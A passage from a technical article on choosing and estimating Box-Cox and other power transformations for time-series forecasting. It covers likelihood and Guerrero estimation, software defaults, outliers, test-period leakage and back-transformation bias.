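Dividing every transformed value w by ẏ^(λ−1) before fitting the model makes residual variances comparable across values of λ. The rescaled transformation, z = w/ẏ^(λ−1), has a slope of exactly 1 at ẏ, so residuals near the typical level of the series are in roughly the original units for every λ. The best λ is then the one that gives the smallest residual variance.

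In the example, ẏ is 40, so the rescaled variance at λ = 0 is 0.961 × 40², or 1,537. This is the lowest value in the last column, as expected for observations that double at each step. Measuring y in thousands would make every entry in that column a million times smaller and leave the ranking unchanged.

The log-likelihood also gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for λ, which contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. An equivalent check is to multiply n by the logarithm of the ratio of the two rescaled variances and compare the result with 3.84. For λ = 1 against λ = 0, this gives 5 × ln(2,976/1,537), or 3.3, so five observations are too few to rule out leaving the data untransformed. Twenty observations with the same variance ratio would give 13.2, which is enough to rule it out.

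Box and Cox meant the estimate of λ as a guide. If it favoured a square root but a logarithm was much easier to interpret, they were prepared to use the logarithm and watch for the uneven variance that remained. Atkinson and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. In 1981, Peter Bickel and Kjell Doksum showed that estimating λ can greatly increase the uncertainty of the other coefficients when the data determine λ poorly. Box and Cox replied that coefficients on an unknown scale have little scientific meaning, and that an analyst should fix a simple λ first.

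The dispute matters less to forecasters, who convert their results back to the original scale whatever λ they use. Rounding λ to a simple value is still common, though a test on a large sample can reject the rounded value. Atkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 509 loyalty-card customers in which, once outliers were removed, tests rejected λ = 1/3 but accepted 0.4.

### The right model changes with λ

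Maximum likelihood needs a model to produce the residuals, but the right ARIMA model depends on λ. Nelson and Granger (1979), in *Experience with Using the Box-Cox Transformation When Forecasting Economic Time Series*, illustrated this with a quarterly US series for net interest. They transformed it with six values of λ, took the change from each quarter to the next, and computed the autocorrelations of the changes, meaning their correlations with the changes one or more quarters earlier:

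| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter earlier | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Two quarters earlier | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ten quarters earlier | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

With 95 observations, sample autocorrelations between about −0.2 and 0.2 are consistent with a true value of zero. At λ = 0, the changes look like pure noise, so the natural model is a random walk, or ARIMA(0,1,0). At λ = 1, the autocorrelations are high and fade slowly, which suggests differencing again. Nelson and Granger identified an ARIMA(1,2,0) model for λ = 1, in which each change in the changes depends on the one before.

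Growth probably explains much of the difference. When a series grows by a roughly constant percentage, its changes in dollars keep getting larger, so neighbouring changes resemble each other. Taking logarithms makes the changes roughly constant. The random walk, if it includes a constant, forecasts by adding the average growth rate to the latest value, while the twice-differenced model extrapolates from the most recent changes.

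Estimating λ is circular because it requires a model, and choosing the model requires λ. An analyst who chooses the model from the untransformed series and then estimates λ could get a λ that suits the wrong model. For net interest, the maximum likelihood estimate of λ was 0.71, which is in the range where a second differencing looks appropriate.

Hopwood, McKeown and Newbold (1982), in *Time Series Forecasting Models Involving Power Transformations*, proposed a way around this. They start with an autoregression, which predicts each value from a fixed number of earlier ones. With enough lags, it can approximate most ARIMA models, and ordinary least squares is enough to fit it. Their procedure is as follows:

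1. For each λ on a grid with steps of 0.05, fit an autoregression with eight lags to the transformed series.
2. Compute the log-likelihood, including the Jacobian term, and keep the λ with the highest value as a preliminary estimate.
3. Transform the series with that λ and use its autocorrelations to choose an ARIMA model.
4. Estimate λ again by maximum likelihood, together with the coefficients of the chosen model.

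They applied it to 96 quarters of earnings per share for two companies. For Weyerhaeuser, the preliminary λ was −0.19 and the final one −0.28, with a standard error of 0.18. For Freeport Minerals, the values were −0.54 and −0.39, with a standard error of 0.21. In both cases, the autocorrelations at the preliminary λ were very close to those at the final λ but quite different from those of the untransformed series, so the preliminary estimate didn't need to be exact. Both final estimates are less than two standard errors from zero, so neither clearly rules out the logarithm.

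Some software estimates λ by fitting a simpler model. According to RDocumentation, the likelihood option in the R package forecast fits a straight-line trend, plus a separate constant for each season if the data are seasonal. The residuals still contain the slow swings that an ARIMA model would predict from recent values. The option therefore finds the best λ for deviations from a trend line, which may not be the best for forecast errors.

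### Guerrero's method

Guerrero avoided the circular problem by leaving the model out. By the slope approximation from the first section, a standard deviation of s around a level m becomes about s × m^(λ−1) after the transformation, which is the same as s/m^(1−λ). If λ stabilises the variance, this ratio should be the same at every level. The method has five steps:

1. Split the series into blocks of equal length, normally one full seasonal cycle each.
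2. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of each block.
3. For a trial value of λ, compute s/m^(1−λ) for each block.
4. Divide the standard deviation of these ratios by their mean, which gives their coefficient of variation.
5. Repeat for other values of λ and keep the one with the lowest coefficient of variation.

Consider a series with three blocks whose means are 100, 200 and 400. The table shows the ratios for two patterns of block standard deviations:

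| λ | Ratios if s is 10, 20, 40 | Coefficient of variation | Ratios if s is 10, 14.1, 20 | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 40 | 0.65 | 10, 14.1, 20 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2 | 0.34 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.071, 0.05 | 0.34 |

In the first pattern, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, and the method gives λ = 0, the logarithm. In the second, it is proportional to the square root of the mean, and the method gives λ = 0.5. Like the residual variances, the ratios are in different units for each λ. Dividing by their mean removes the units, so the method needs no Jacobian term.

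Chhay's *R/guerrero.R* implements the criterion in a function of about ten lines. Programs differ in how they form the blocks. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Box-Cox Transformation for Time Series* describes dropping any leftover observations from the start of the series, so ten quarterly observations become two blocks of four. The R package feasts uses all the data, which can produce a slightly different λ.

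Non-seasonal series have no natural block length. Guerrero originally advised blocks of two, to lose as little information as possible, but two values give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. In *Variance Stabilizing Power Transformation for Time Series*, Guerrero and Perera (2004) compared blocks of three and four in simulations and preferred four because it gave less bias.

They also derived a confidence interval for λ, which contains every λ whose coefficient of variation is below the minimum multiplied by an expansion factor. The factor depends mainly on the number of blocks. For a 95% interval and no correlation between neighbouring blocks, it is 7.87 with two blocks, 1.90 with six and 1.19 with fifty. These values exclude a further correction that they obtained by simulation.

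Their first example was 77 months of sales by an engineering firm, which Chatfield and Prothero had modelled in logarithms in 1973, with disappointing forecasts. The estimate from six blocks was 0.254, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.48. This interval narrowly excludes 0, the value that corresponds to the logarithm. The 99% interval includes 0, as does the 95% interval if one assumes that the blocks are uncorrelated.

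The second example was 82 observations from A. J. Nicholson's blowfly data. The estimate of λ was 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 1.29, so the logarithm, the square root and no transformation were all compatible with the data. An earlier Bayesian analysis had given 0.39 with a standard error of 0.001, but it assumed a particular model and allowed only values between 0.30 and 0.50. When Guerrero and Perera fitted a first-order autoregression, its coefficient hardly changed with λ, going from 0.735 at λ = 1 to 0.726 at 0.39 and 0.712 at 0. The choice of λ makes little difference to the model for this series, unlike for net interest.

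A weakness of Guerrero's method is that, because it uses no model, the standard deviation of a block includes any trend and seasonality within it as well as the errors. The earlier 120-month series with the quadratic trend needed no transformation, because its errors were normal with a constant standard deviation of 20. But its trend is almost flat at the start and climbs by about 19 a month at the end. In blocks of twelve months, the typical standard deviation therefore rises from about 20 to about 72 while the mean rises from about 105 to 1,194. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square root of the mean, so the method would give a λ of about 0.5. The square root would straighten the trend, but it would also make the errors about 3.6 times as large at the start of the series as at the end.

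With blocks of two months, the typical standard deviation would rise only from 20 to about 24.5, but each estimate would be very noisy. A better check is to remove the trend first and see whether the spread of what remains still grows with the level.

In a strongly seasonal series, the standard deviation within each block mostly measures the seasonal swing. Guerrero's λ then makes the seasonality additive, which is often what the forecaster wants, but it may not make the error variance constant.

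### When no λ makes the errors normal

Maximum likelihood assumes that some λ makes the errors normal. Nelson and Granger tested this on 21 US economic series, including stock prices, unemployment and retail sales. They fitted an ARIMA model to each series three times, with λ estimated, set to 0 and set to 1, and measured the skewness and excess kurtosis of the residuals. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a normal distribution.

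The residuals looked normal at the estimated λ for only five of the 21 series. Estimating λ helped with the tails, since excess kurtosis was lowest at the estimated λ for 12 series. But skewness was lowest at the estimated λ for only eight series, and lowest without a transformation for ten. Most of the series had clearly too heavy tails, which a power transformation is poorly suited to correct.

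In the most extreme case, excess kurtosis was 189 at the estimated λ of −0.23, 212 at λ = 0 and 174 at λ = 1. In a sample of a few hundred observations, values this high mean that one or two residuals are far larger than the rest. No λ can fix that, and such outliers can also distort the estimate of λ. Atkinson and colleagues warn that the wrong transformation can make ordinary observations look like outliers, so re-estimating λ without the suspect values is worthwhile.

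Proietti and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?*, responded to this problem with an estimator that does not assume normality. It looks for the λ that gives the smallest one-step prediction error variance, and it gets that variance from the periodogram, so it needs no ARIMA model either. The periodogram shows how much of a series' variance comes from cycles of each length. The method works as follows:

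1. For each λ on a grid from −2 to 2, transform the series and rescale it with the geometric mean, as in maximum likelihood.
2. Difference the result to remove trend and seasonality. For monthly data, they subtracted the value twelve months earlier.
3. Compute the periodogram and combine neighbouring values in groups of three.
4. Average the logarithms of the combined values, correct for bias and take the exponential. The result estimates the one-step prediction error variance.
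5. Keep the λ with the smallest variance.

Step 4 uses a theorem by Szegő and Kolmogorov. If f(ω) is the spectral density, the true function that the periodogram estimates, the one-step prediction error variance is

σ² = exp[(1/2π) ∫ ln(2πf(ω)) dω],

with the integral running from −π to π. In other words, the prediction error variance is the geometric mean of 2πf(ω), while the total variance of the series is its arithmetic mean. The two are equal when the spectrum is flat, because the past then gives a linear model nothing to work with. The more uneven the spectrum, the more predictable the series. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock, the total variance is 5.3 times the prediction error variance.

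The bias correction is needed because the periodogram is very noisy, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. For single periodogram values, the shortfall is 0.577 (Euler's constant). Combining values in threes reduces the noise in the final estimate. Proietti and Lütkepohl's simulations suggested that with larger groups, the added bias would outweigh the further reduction in noise.

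This criterion is similar to normal maximum likelihood, which, with the geometric-mean rescaling, also minimises a one-step error variance. The two methods obtain that variance differently. Their justifications also differ, because a small prediction error is a reasonable goal whatever the shape of the errors, while normal maximum likelihood assumes they are normal. But the λ with the smallest error variance may not make the errors normal, so prediction intervals that assume normality may still be wrong.

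The method also assumes that the same differencing is right for every λ, and the net interest series gives reason to doubt this. Seasonal differencing can push some periodogram values close to zero, and their logarithms sharply lower the average. But when Proietti and Lütkepohl left out the seasonal frequencies, the estimated variance changed by about the same proportion for every λ, and the estimates of λ did not change.

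Nelson and Granger suggested choosing λ more directly, by taking the value that gives the best forecasts on the original scale. They thought this would be demanding to apply, and expected it to give quite different values from maximum likelihood.

### How precise are the estimates?

Nelson and Granger also simulated series with a known λ. On the transformed scale, each change was 0.6 times the previous change plus a constant and a random error. They generated 100 series for each setting and estimated λ from 100 observations of each. With normal errors, the estimates were as follows:

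| True λ | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 | 0.085 | −0.200 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.298 | −0.275 | 1.267 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.565 | −0.464 | 2.464 |

The estimates were close to the truth on average, but individual estimates could be far off. When the true λ was 1, about 95% of estimates would fall between −0.18 and 2.08, so a series that needs no transformation could appear to need a logarithm. With strongly skewed errors (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom), the standard deviation of the estimates rose to 0.88, and using the estimated λ did not bring the residuals closer to normal.

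Nelson and Granger concluded that the estimate becomes less precise as the true λ rises. Their simulation design probably explains much of this. With the settings they report, the level of the series would rise about twelvefold over the 100 observations when λ is 0, but by only about three-quarters when λ is 0.5 and a third when λ is 1. When data vary little relative to their level, a moderate λ hardly changes their shape, so they contain little information about λ. A forecaster can get a rough idea of the precision to expect by dividing the highest level of the series by the lowest.

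Estimates from real series vary widely too. Nelson and Granger's 21 estimates ranged from −1.52 to 6.62, with a median of 0.63. The size of an estimate was a poor guide to its significance. The estimate of −1.52 was not significantly different from zero, but the estimate of −0.23, from the series with extreme outliers, was. The test assumes normal errors, so it is doubtful in both cases.

Proietti and Lütkepohl applied their method to 530 monthly series of industrial production and retail turnover from Europe and the United States. The estimates had a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.64, a spread that reflects both real differences between the series and sampling error. For French clothing production, the estimate was 0.28, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.61. Proietti and Lütkepohl caution that such intervals may be too narrow in finite samples, so the logarithm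 could still be adequate for that series.

The 95% interval for λ excluded 1 (no transformation) for only 99 of the 530 series, and 94 of those 99 intervals included 0 (a logarithm). Most of these series therefore provide no clear evidence for a transformation, and where there is evidence, the estimated λ is rarely distinguishable from a logarithm. Reporting λ to two decimal places implies more precision than most series can support.

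### When the calculation breaks down

When the model is only a constant mean, the Box-Cox log-likelihood has a single peak, so a simple search should find it. The search can still fail if its intermediate results exceed about 1.8 × 10^308, the largest number that standard double precision can store.

Xu (2025) demonstrated this in *Power Transform* with the earlier example of 10, 10, 10 and 9.9. A direct implementation of the formula returned a λ of 156.5 instead of about 358, along with overflow warnings. Computing the variance requires squaring the deviations, which overflows once they reach about 10^154. For these data, that happens at a λ of just over 156. Beyond that point, the computed variance is infinite and the log-likelihood is minus infinity, so the search stopped at the edge of the range it could evaluate.

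Xu and Cormode found that such failures are most likely when the data are all above 1 or all below 1, are highly skewed and vary very little. Real data can have these features. One of their examples is the year of sale in a dataset of house prices, a column of numbers all close to 2,000. They combined several remedies:

- Compute the variance from logarithms. The likelihood needs only ln σ̂², and the logarithm of 10^358 is just 824. Their method subtracts the largest logarithm before taking exponentials, so no intermediate result overflows.
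- Drop the constant. Subtracting 1 from y^λ doesn't affect the variance, but it can destroy the information in the data. If y is 10 and λ is −20, y^λ is 10^−20, and a computer that keeps about 16 digits rounds 10^−20 − 1 to exactly −1.
- Take λ out of the variance. Computing ln Var(y^λ) − 2 ln|λ|, instead of dividing each value by λ first, avoids huge numbers when λ is close to zero.
- Limit λ. The search considers only values of λ that keep the largest transformed value below a chosen bound.

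They also recommend a search method that uses only the log-likelihood, because its derivative contains terms that can overflow. SciPy uses their code, and its ymax argument sets the bound on the transformed values. The stable calculation takes about 0.27 milliseconds for 1,000 values instead of 0.013, but the difference is negligible for most forecasting work.

An older remedy, from the R package MASS, is to divide the data by their mean before estimating λ. In Xu's example, this gives the correct 357.55. Dividing by the mean works for Box-Cox but not for Yeo-Johnson, whose λ depends on the data's unit of measurement.

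A numerically correct λ can still be useless. The data in Xu's example are three equal values and one lower one, and any increasing function preserves that pattern. Their skewness is therefore −1.15 at every λ, and no such transformation can make them more normal. An estimate far outside the usual range of about −1 to 2 often means that the series varies too little for the transformation to matter, and the forecaster can usually leave the series on its original scale.

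## Can software choose the transformation automatically?

Most statistical software can choose a transformation with one line of code, but the common tools optimise different things, and few measure how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

### Default settings

R's forecast package estimates λ itself when the user sets lambda = "auto". The lower bound of this search is −0.9, according to Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild's *Box Cox Transformation*. The estimation function uses Guerrero's method unless the user asks for maximum likelihood, and its upper limit is 2, according to Chhay and Hyndman's *BoxCox.lambda*. It returns λ = 1 for a series of two seasonal cycles or fewer, and it rules out negative values of λ if the data include zeros or negative numbers. It gives a single estimate without a confidence interval, so the user cannot tell whether 0.7 is distinguishable from 1.

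The feasts package has the same bounds. R Documentation's *Guerrero's method for Box Cox lambda selection* gives a default block length of two observations, so anyone who calls the function directly on monthly data should set the length to 12. Minitab also uses Guerrero's method but rounds λ to 0.5 or the nearest integer, so an estimate of 0.41 becomes 0.5, a square root transformation.

Python users often rely on scikit-learn's *PowerTransformer*, which applies Yeo-Johnson by default and estimates λ for each column separately by maximum likelihood. It does not model trend or seasonality. It standardises the data only after transforming them, so λ depends on the unit of measurement. The documentation's example includes a column with the values 2, 2 and 5, for which the estimated λ is −3.1. The standardised output is −0.707, −0.707 and 1.414, the same as standardising the original values would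 give. The software reports a λ even though none can change the shape of this column, as was also true of the earlier values 10, 10, 10 and 9.9.

### How bestNormalize compares families

The R package bestNormalize chooses among whole families. Peterson (2021), in *Finding Optimal Normalizing Transformations via bestNormalize*, describes the procedure:

1. Take a list of candidates. The defaults are Box-Cox (for positive data), Yeo-Johnson, a logarithm, a square root, arsinh, an exponential, rank-based normalisation and no transformation.
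2. Split the observations at random into ten groups. Fit each candidate to nine groups and apply it to the tenth.
3. Divide the normal distribution into bins of equal probability, and compare the number of transformed values in each bin (O) with the number expected (E). Pearson's statistic is P = Σ(O − E)²/E.
4. Divide P by its degrees of freedom, which gives a value near 1 for normal data.
5. Repeat until every group has been the test group, then repeat the whole process with new random splits, five times in all. Average the results and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

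For 250 simulated values from a right-skewed gamma distribution, Box-Cox had the best (lowest) score at 1.04, followed by the square root at 1.14, rank-based normalisation at 1.18 and Yeo-Johnson at 1.19. The untransformed data scored 3.01. Peterson notes that a simple transformation is sometimes almost as effective as the best-scoring one and easier to interpret, as the square root was here.

Testing on held-out data is essential because rank-based normalisation places the training values exactly at the normal quantiles. In simulations by Peterson and Cavanaugh, its in-sample score was 0.01 for all five distributions they tried, far below what truly normal data would give. They therefore also scored each method on new data from the same distribution, averaging over 10,000 simulations:

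| Method and training size | Right-skewed | Left-skewed | Two peaks | Heavy-tailed mixture | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-Cox, 100 | 1.16 | 2.15 | 3.62 | 7.11 | 3.76 |
| Yeo-Johnson, 100 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 3.63 | 7.12 | 4.39 |
| Rank-based, 100 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| Box-Cox, 1,000 | 1.04 | 6.14 | 13.76 | 58.12 | 34.66 |
| Yeo-Johnson, 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.77 | 13.81 | 58.10 | 45.57 |
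| Rank-based, 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

Rank-based normalisation was the only method that worked for every distribution shape. For right skew, the usual reason for transforming a series, Box-Cox did slightly better at every sample size.

When a transformation fails to normalise the data, its score rises with the sample size because more data make the same departure from normality easier to detect. Scores from series of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Short series can also have too few observations per group. Peterson's rule of thumb is about 20, but ten years of monthly data provide only 12 with the default settings. He recommends five groups or fewer for small samples, and warns that the choice of transformation can then depend on the random split.

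The default logarithm also needs checking when a series contains zeros. Peterson's *Normalizing Transformation Functions* gives 0.001 as the default constant added to a series whose minimum is zero. In the earlier example with many zeros, that constant produced the lowest skewness but reduced the series almost to an on/off signal.

Peterson and Cavanaugh also tested rank-based normalisation in a prediction task, using data on 6,283 advertised cars. They transformed price, mileage and age, and fitted a linear regression. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 80.6% of the prices and were on average 8% narrower than those from a regression on the original scale, which contained 86.5%. The transformed prices were close to normal, but the regression's residuals were still far from normal, with a P/df of 10.5.

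### When trend or seasonality shapes the histogram

Choosing a transformation for a time series by a normality statistic can make the errors worse. The 120-month series with a quadratic trend from the first section has normal errors with constant variance, so it needs no transformation. The table compares three criteria for this series. The rescaled variances are those from the previous section and include the Jacobian term. Lower values are better for all three criteria.

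| Transformation | P/df of the raw series | Rescaled variance around a constant mean | Rescaled variance around the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 130,000 | 400 |
| Square root | 3.5 | 99,000 | 560 |
| Logarithm | 3.4 | 95,000 | 1,300 |
| Rank-based | 0 | – | – |

(Approximate values. P/df uses six bins, and the last column assumes that the model captures the trend exactly on each scale.)

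Both criteria that ignore the trend favour the logarithm over leaving the series untransformed, but the ranking reverses once the model accounts for the trend. Without the trend, the likelihood evidence for the logarithm looks overwhelming, since 120 times the logarithm of the variance ratio is about 38, against a threshold of 3.84. The Jacobian term therefore does not prevent a wrong choice if the likelihood comes from the wrong model. The likelihood option in R's forecast package is less exposed to this problem because it allows for a straight-line trend and seasonality, the only adjustments Chhay and Hyndman describe.

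Seasonality can mislead in the same way. If a shop sells about 100 items in most months and about 400 every December, its monthly sales have a skewness of about 3, even if the errors are symmetric.

Rank-based normalisation has the best normality score in the table because it puts exactly 20 of the 120 observations in each bin, as it would for any series without ties. But it can distort new observations that fall outside the range of the data. Suppose a series rises by one unit a month from 1 to 120. The last step, from 119 to 120, raises the transformed value by 0.40, from 2.24 to 2.64. Beyond 120, the method switches to its extrapolation curve, where a rise to 121 adds only 0.02.

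A model that repeats the last transformed change therefore forecasts about 140 for the next month instead of 121. Repeating the average transformed change gives 122 for that month, but about 147 a year ahead, when the line would reach 132.

The cross-validation in bestNormalize does not reveal this weakness because each random group contains both early and late months. Nearly all test values therefore lie within the training range, unlike the future values of a growing series.

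### Choosing by forecast accuracy

A third option, which Nelson and Granger suggested, is to choose the transformation whose forecasts have the smallest error on the original scale. This comparison needs no Jacobian term, because every candidate's errors are in the same units. It can include transformations from any family, even rank-based normalisation, and can be made at the forecast horizon that matters to the user. The error also reflects every step in producing the forecast, including the choice of model and the back-transformation.

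The main drawback of choosing λ by forecast loss is noise. The loss uses only the observations in the evaluation period, whereas a likelihood uses all of them, and forecasts made from neighbouring dates have similar errors. This method also takes more computing, since each candidate λ needs a new model at each forecast date. The best λ for absolute error one month ahead may not be the best for squared error a year ahead.

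Shang (2015), in *On the selection of optimal Box-Cox transformation parameter for modeling and forecasting*, applied this approach to Australian fertility rates for each year of age from 15 to 49. The model summarised the age pattern with a few principal components (typical patterns of change across ages) and forecast each one with an ARIMA model. Shang first fitted the model to data from 1921–1972, then used forecasts for 1973–1989 to choose λ, and kept 1990–2006 for the final test.

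For each λ between 0 and 1, Shang made forecasts up to 17 years ahead, adding one year of data at a time. The chosen λ minimised the median, across the 17 horizons, of the mean absolute error. Absolute error suits this purpose because Shang's back-transformed forecasts were medians. The result was λ = 0.46, which Shang compared on the test period with the logarithm and with λ = 0.4, the best value in an earlier study by Hyndman and Booth:

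| Mean absolute error | λ = 0.46 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 0.00117 | 0.00120 | 0.00235 |
| 10 years ahead | 0.00697 | 0.00735 | 0.01180 |
| 17 years ahead | 0.00992 | 0.01179 | 0.01830 |
| Average of all 17 horizons | 0.00614 | 0.00648 | 0.01067 |

On average, the chosen λ reduced the error by 42% compared with the logarithm, but by only 5% compared with λ = 0.4. It also improved the 80% prediction intervals, with an average interval score 35% lower than the logarithm's. (The interval score adds penalties for missed observations to the width of the interval, so lower is better.)

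The logarithm probably performed poorly because fertility is very low at the youngest and oldest ages, where logarithms magnify small changes. The study covers one country and one test period, and it does not test an exact square root or untransformed data. It provides strong evidence against using the logarithm here, but only weak evidence that 0.46 is better than 0.5.

Likelihood can still be a reasonable substitute for forecast loss when the loss is too noisy or slow to compute. Xu and Cormode varied the Yeo-Johnson λ in classification tasks on three datasets, using one input variable at a time. The maximum likelihood λ did not always give the best accuracy, but it was competitive on all three. These were not forecasting tasks, so the results provide little evidence about trend and seasonality.

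### How outliers pull the estimate

A single wrong number can determine an automatic choice. Suppose a monthly series covers six years, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in every year. If someone enters one value as 1,000 instead of 100, that year's mean rises to 175 and its standard deviation to about 260. Guerrero's method then treats the spread as growing very steeply with the level. The ratios it compares would be equal only at a λ of about −4.8, so a search with a lower bound of −0.9 stops at that bound. A λ that low can make the upper limit of a prediction interval infinite (see Section 2).

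Maximum likelihood is just as vulnerable, because one distant value can dominate the variance. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that a single outlier can move the estimate arbitrarily far. They give two examples from a dataset of 297 cars:

| Variable | Outliers | λ by maximum likelihood | λ by their robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | Three plug-in cars, at 235, 235 and 470 | −0.11 | 0.84 |
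| Weight | Five low values, including a car wrongly listed at 210 kg | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Most of the fuel-economy values were already close to normally distributed, but three outlying plug-in cars led maximum likelihood estimation to give a transformation close to a logarithm, which skewed the rest of the data. For weight, the outliers instead hid the need for a strong transformation.

Their robust method estimates λ in three steps:

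1. Find a first estimate by matching the transformed values to normal quantiles. The method caps the penalty for each mismatch, so a distant point cannot dominate. This step uses the version of the transformation that continues as a straight line in the tail, described in Section 2.
2. Transform the data with that λ, discard values more than about 2.6 robust standard deviations from the centre, and estimate λ by maximum likelihood from the rest.
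3. Repeat step 2 once with the new λ.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tested the method on simulated data with up to 15% outliers. When the outliers were far from the rest of the data, ordinary maximum likelihood and an earlier robust method had much larger errors than their method. The earlier method, which Raymond Carroll proposed in 1980, replaces only the variance. Trimming a fixed share of the data worked well only when that share matched the true share of outliers, which an analyst rarely knows.

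The robust method fails once badly placed outliers make up about 15% of the data. This limit is low for a robust method because skewness shows mainly in the tails, where changing a modest number of values can completely change the apparent shape.

These tests used separate observations, not time series. In the shop example, the December peaks make up 8% of the months, so the method could discard every December as an outlier. Forecasters should therefore look for outliers in the residuals of a seasonal model and check how much λ changes without them.

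### Leakage from the test period

Leakage occurs when information from the test period influences the forecasts under test. It happens if a forecaster estimates λ from the whole series and only then splits the data. In a rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the forecast from successive dates, each training window needs its own estimate:

1. Estimate λ, and any added constant or scale, from the data up to the forecast date.
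2. Transform those data and fit the model.
3. Forecast, and back-transform with the same λ.
4. Move the date forward and start again from step 1.

The R package mlr3forecast estimates λ from the training data, stores it and reuses it for the back-transformation. In scikit-learn, the fit method estimates λ and the transform method applies it. This separation prevents leakage only if the user calls fit on the training data alone.

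Leakage may change little with a single λ and a long history, but with rank-based normalisation it can hide a failure completely. In the series that climbs from 1 to 120, repeating the last transformed change gave a forecast of 140 instead of 121. If the forecaster fits the transformation to all 132 months and then holds back the last 12, the value for month 121 lies inside the known range, and the same rule forecasts almost exactly 121. That accuracy depends on data that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

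Choosing the transformation family can also leak information from the test period. A forecaster who tries eight transformations on the test period and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy. Shang avoided this by choosing λ on data from 1973–1989 and measuring accuracy on data from 1990–2006.

### A short list or a fine search?

A forecaster can compare no transformation, the square root and the logarithm instead of searching a continuous range of λ. The main argument for this is that most series contain too little information to justify a finer choice. As the previous section showed, the interval around an estimate of λ often includes several simple values. A fine search then partly fits noise, and λ may jump from one training window to the next, changing the forecasts for no good reason. Three candidates are also few enough to compare by forecast loss, and none of them puts an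 upper bound on the transformed values.

The argument for a fine search is that the best λ may lie between the listed options. If the λ that stabilises the variance is 0.25, for example, then after either a logarithm or a square root the standard deviation of the errors still changes by a factor of the fourth root of the change in level. That is a difference of only 19% if the level doubles, but 78% if it grows tenfold, which could noticeably distort prediction intervals. Some data also need a λ outside the list, such as the reciprocal that suited Box and Cox's survival times.

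Shang's results fit both arguments. The logarithm alone would have been a poor default, but parameter values of 0.4 and 0.46 performed similarly, so a list that included the square root would probably have achieved most of the gain.

The short list is safer for a typical business series with a few years of monthly data. A fine search is more worthwhile when the history is long and the level varies widely, or when many related series can share one λ, as the 35 ages did in Shang's study.

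## Why are back-transformed forecasts biased, and how is the bias corrected?

Back-transforming the point forecast usually gives a number below the mean on the original scale, regardless of how the forecaster chooses λ. This happens because the inverse function is curved, so more historical data does not remove the shortfall.

The general result is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. Let h be the inverse of the transformation, and μ the mean of the forecast distribution on the transformed scale. If h is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, it never falls below its tangent line at μ:

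h(w) ≥ h(μ) + h′(μ)(w − μ).

Averaging both sides over the forecast distribution removes the last term, because w − μ averages zero, and leaves E[h(w)] ≥ h(μ). The left side is the mean on the original scale, and the right side is the uncorrected forecast. The Box-Cox inverse is convex when λ is below 1, so the uncorrected forecast is too low, but it is concave when λ is above 1, which makes the forecast too high.

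This argument holds even if the errors aren't normal and the data aren't skewed. In *TranSUN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on samples from eight distributions, some right-skewed, some left-skewed and some symmetric. When the target was ln(1 + y), the back-transformed predictions were below the true mean for all eight, by 2% to 53%. When the target was y², they were above it for all eight, by 2% to 175%.

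In the sales example from the first section, the median is 100 and the log-scale standard deviation is 0.5. The mean is then 113.3, so the uncorrected forecast of 100 is about 12% too low.

### Totals and hierarchies

For a single month, a planner might reasonably prefer the median. The bias matters more when forecasts are added up. Twelve months like the one above have medians that sum to 1,200, but the expected total for the year is 12 × 113.3, or about 1,360. The mean of a total is the sum of the monthly means, whether or not the months are related, but the same is not generally true of medians. If the monthly errors are independent, the median of the annual total is about 1,340, and sales exceed 1,200 in roughly 77% of years. The chance of an exceptionally good month has little effect on that month's median, but most years contain one or two good months, which raise the total.

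The same problem affects hierarchical forecasts, such as a retailer's forecasts for products, stores and regions. Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* gives these as a case that calls for means, because the forecasts must add up. MinT (minimum trace), a common method of adjusting separate forecasts so that they add up, assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased.

*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) examines this assumption when the data are proportions and MinT works on the logit scale, w = ln(p/(1 − p)). Back-transformation introduces a bias of about ½h″(μ)σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance on the transformed scale and h″ is the second derivative of the inverse transformation. Because the inverse logit is S-shaped, the uncorrected forecast is too low for proportions below one half and too high for those above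 it. With μ = −2 and σ = 0.5, for example, the uncorrected forecast is 0.119 and the mean is about 0.129.

### Exact corrections for normal errors

In the formulas below, m is the uncorrected forecast, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast distribution on the transformed scale.

For the logarithm, suppose w is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying its density by e^w gives e^(μ + σ²/2) times a normal density centred at μ + σ². That density integrates to 1, so the mean of e^w is e^(μ + σ²/2), or m × e^(σ²/2), where m = e^μ. In the sales example, σ is 0.5, so the correction factor is e^0.125, or 1.133. The factor is 1.005 when σ is 0.1 and 1.65 when σ is 1.

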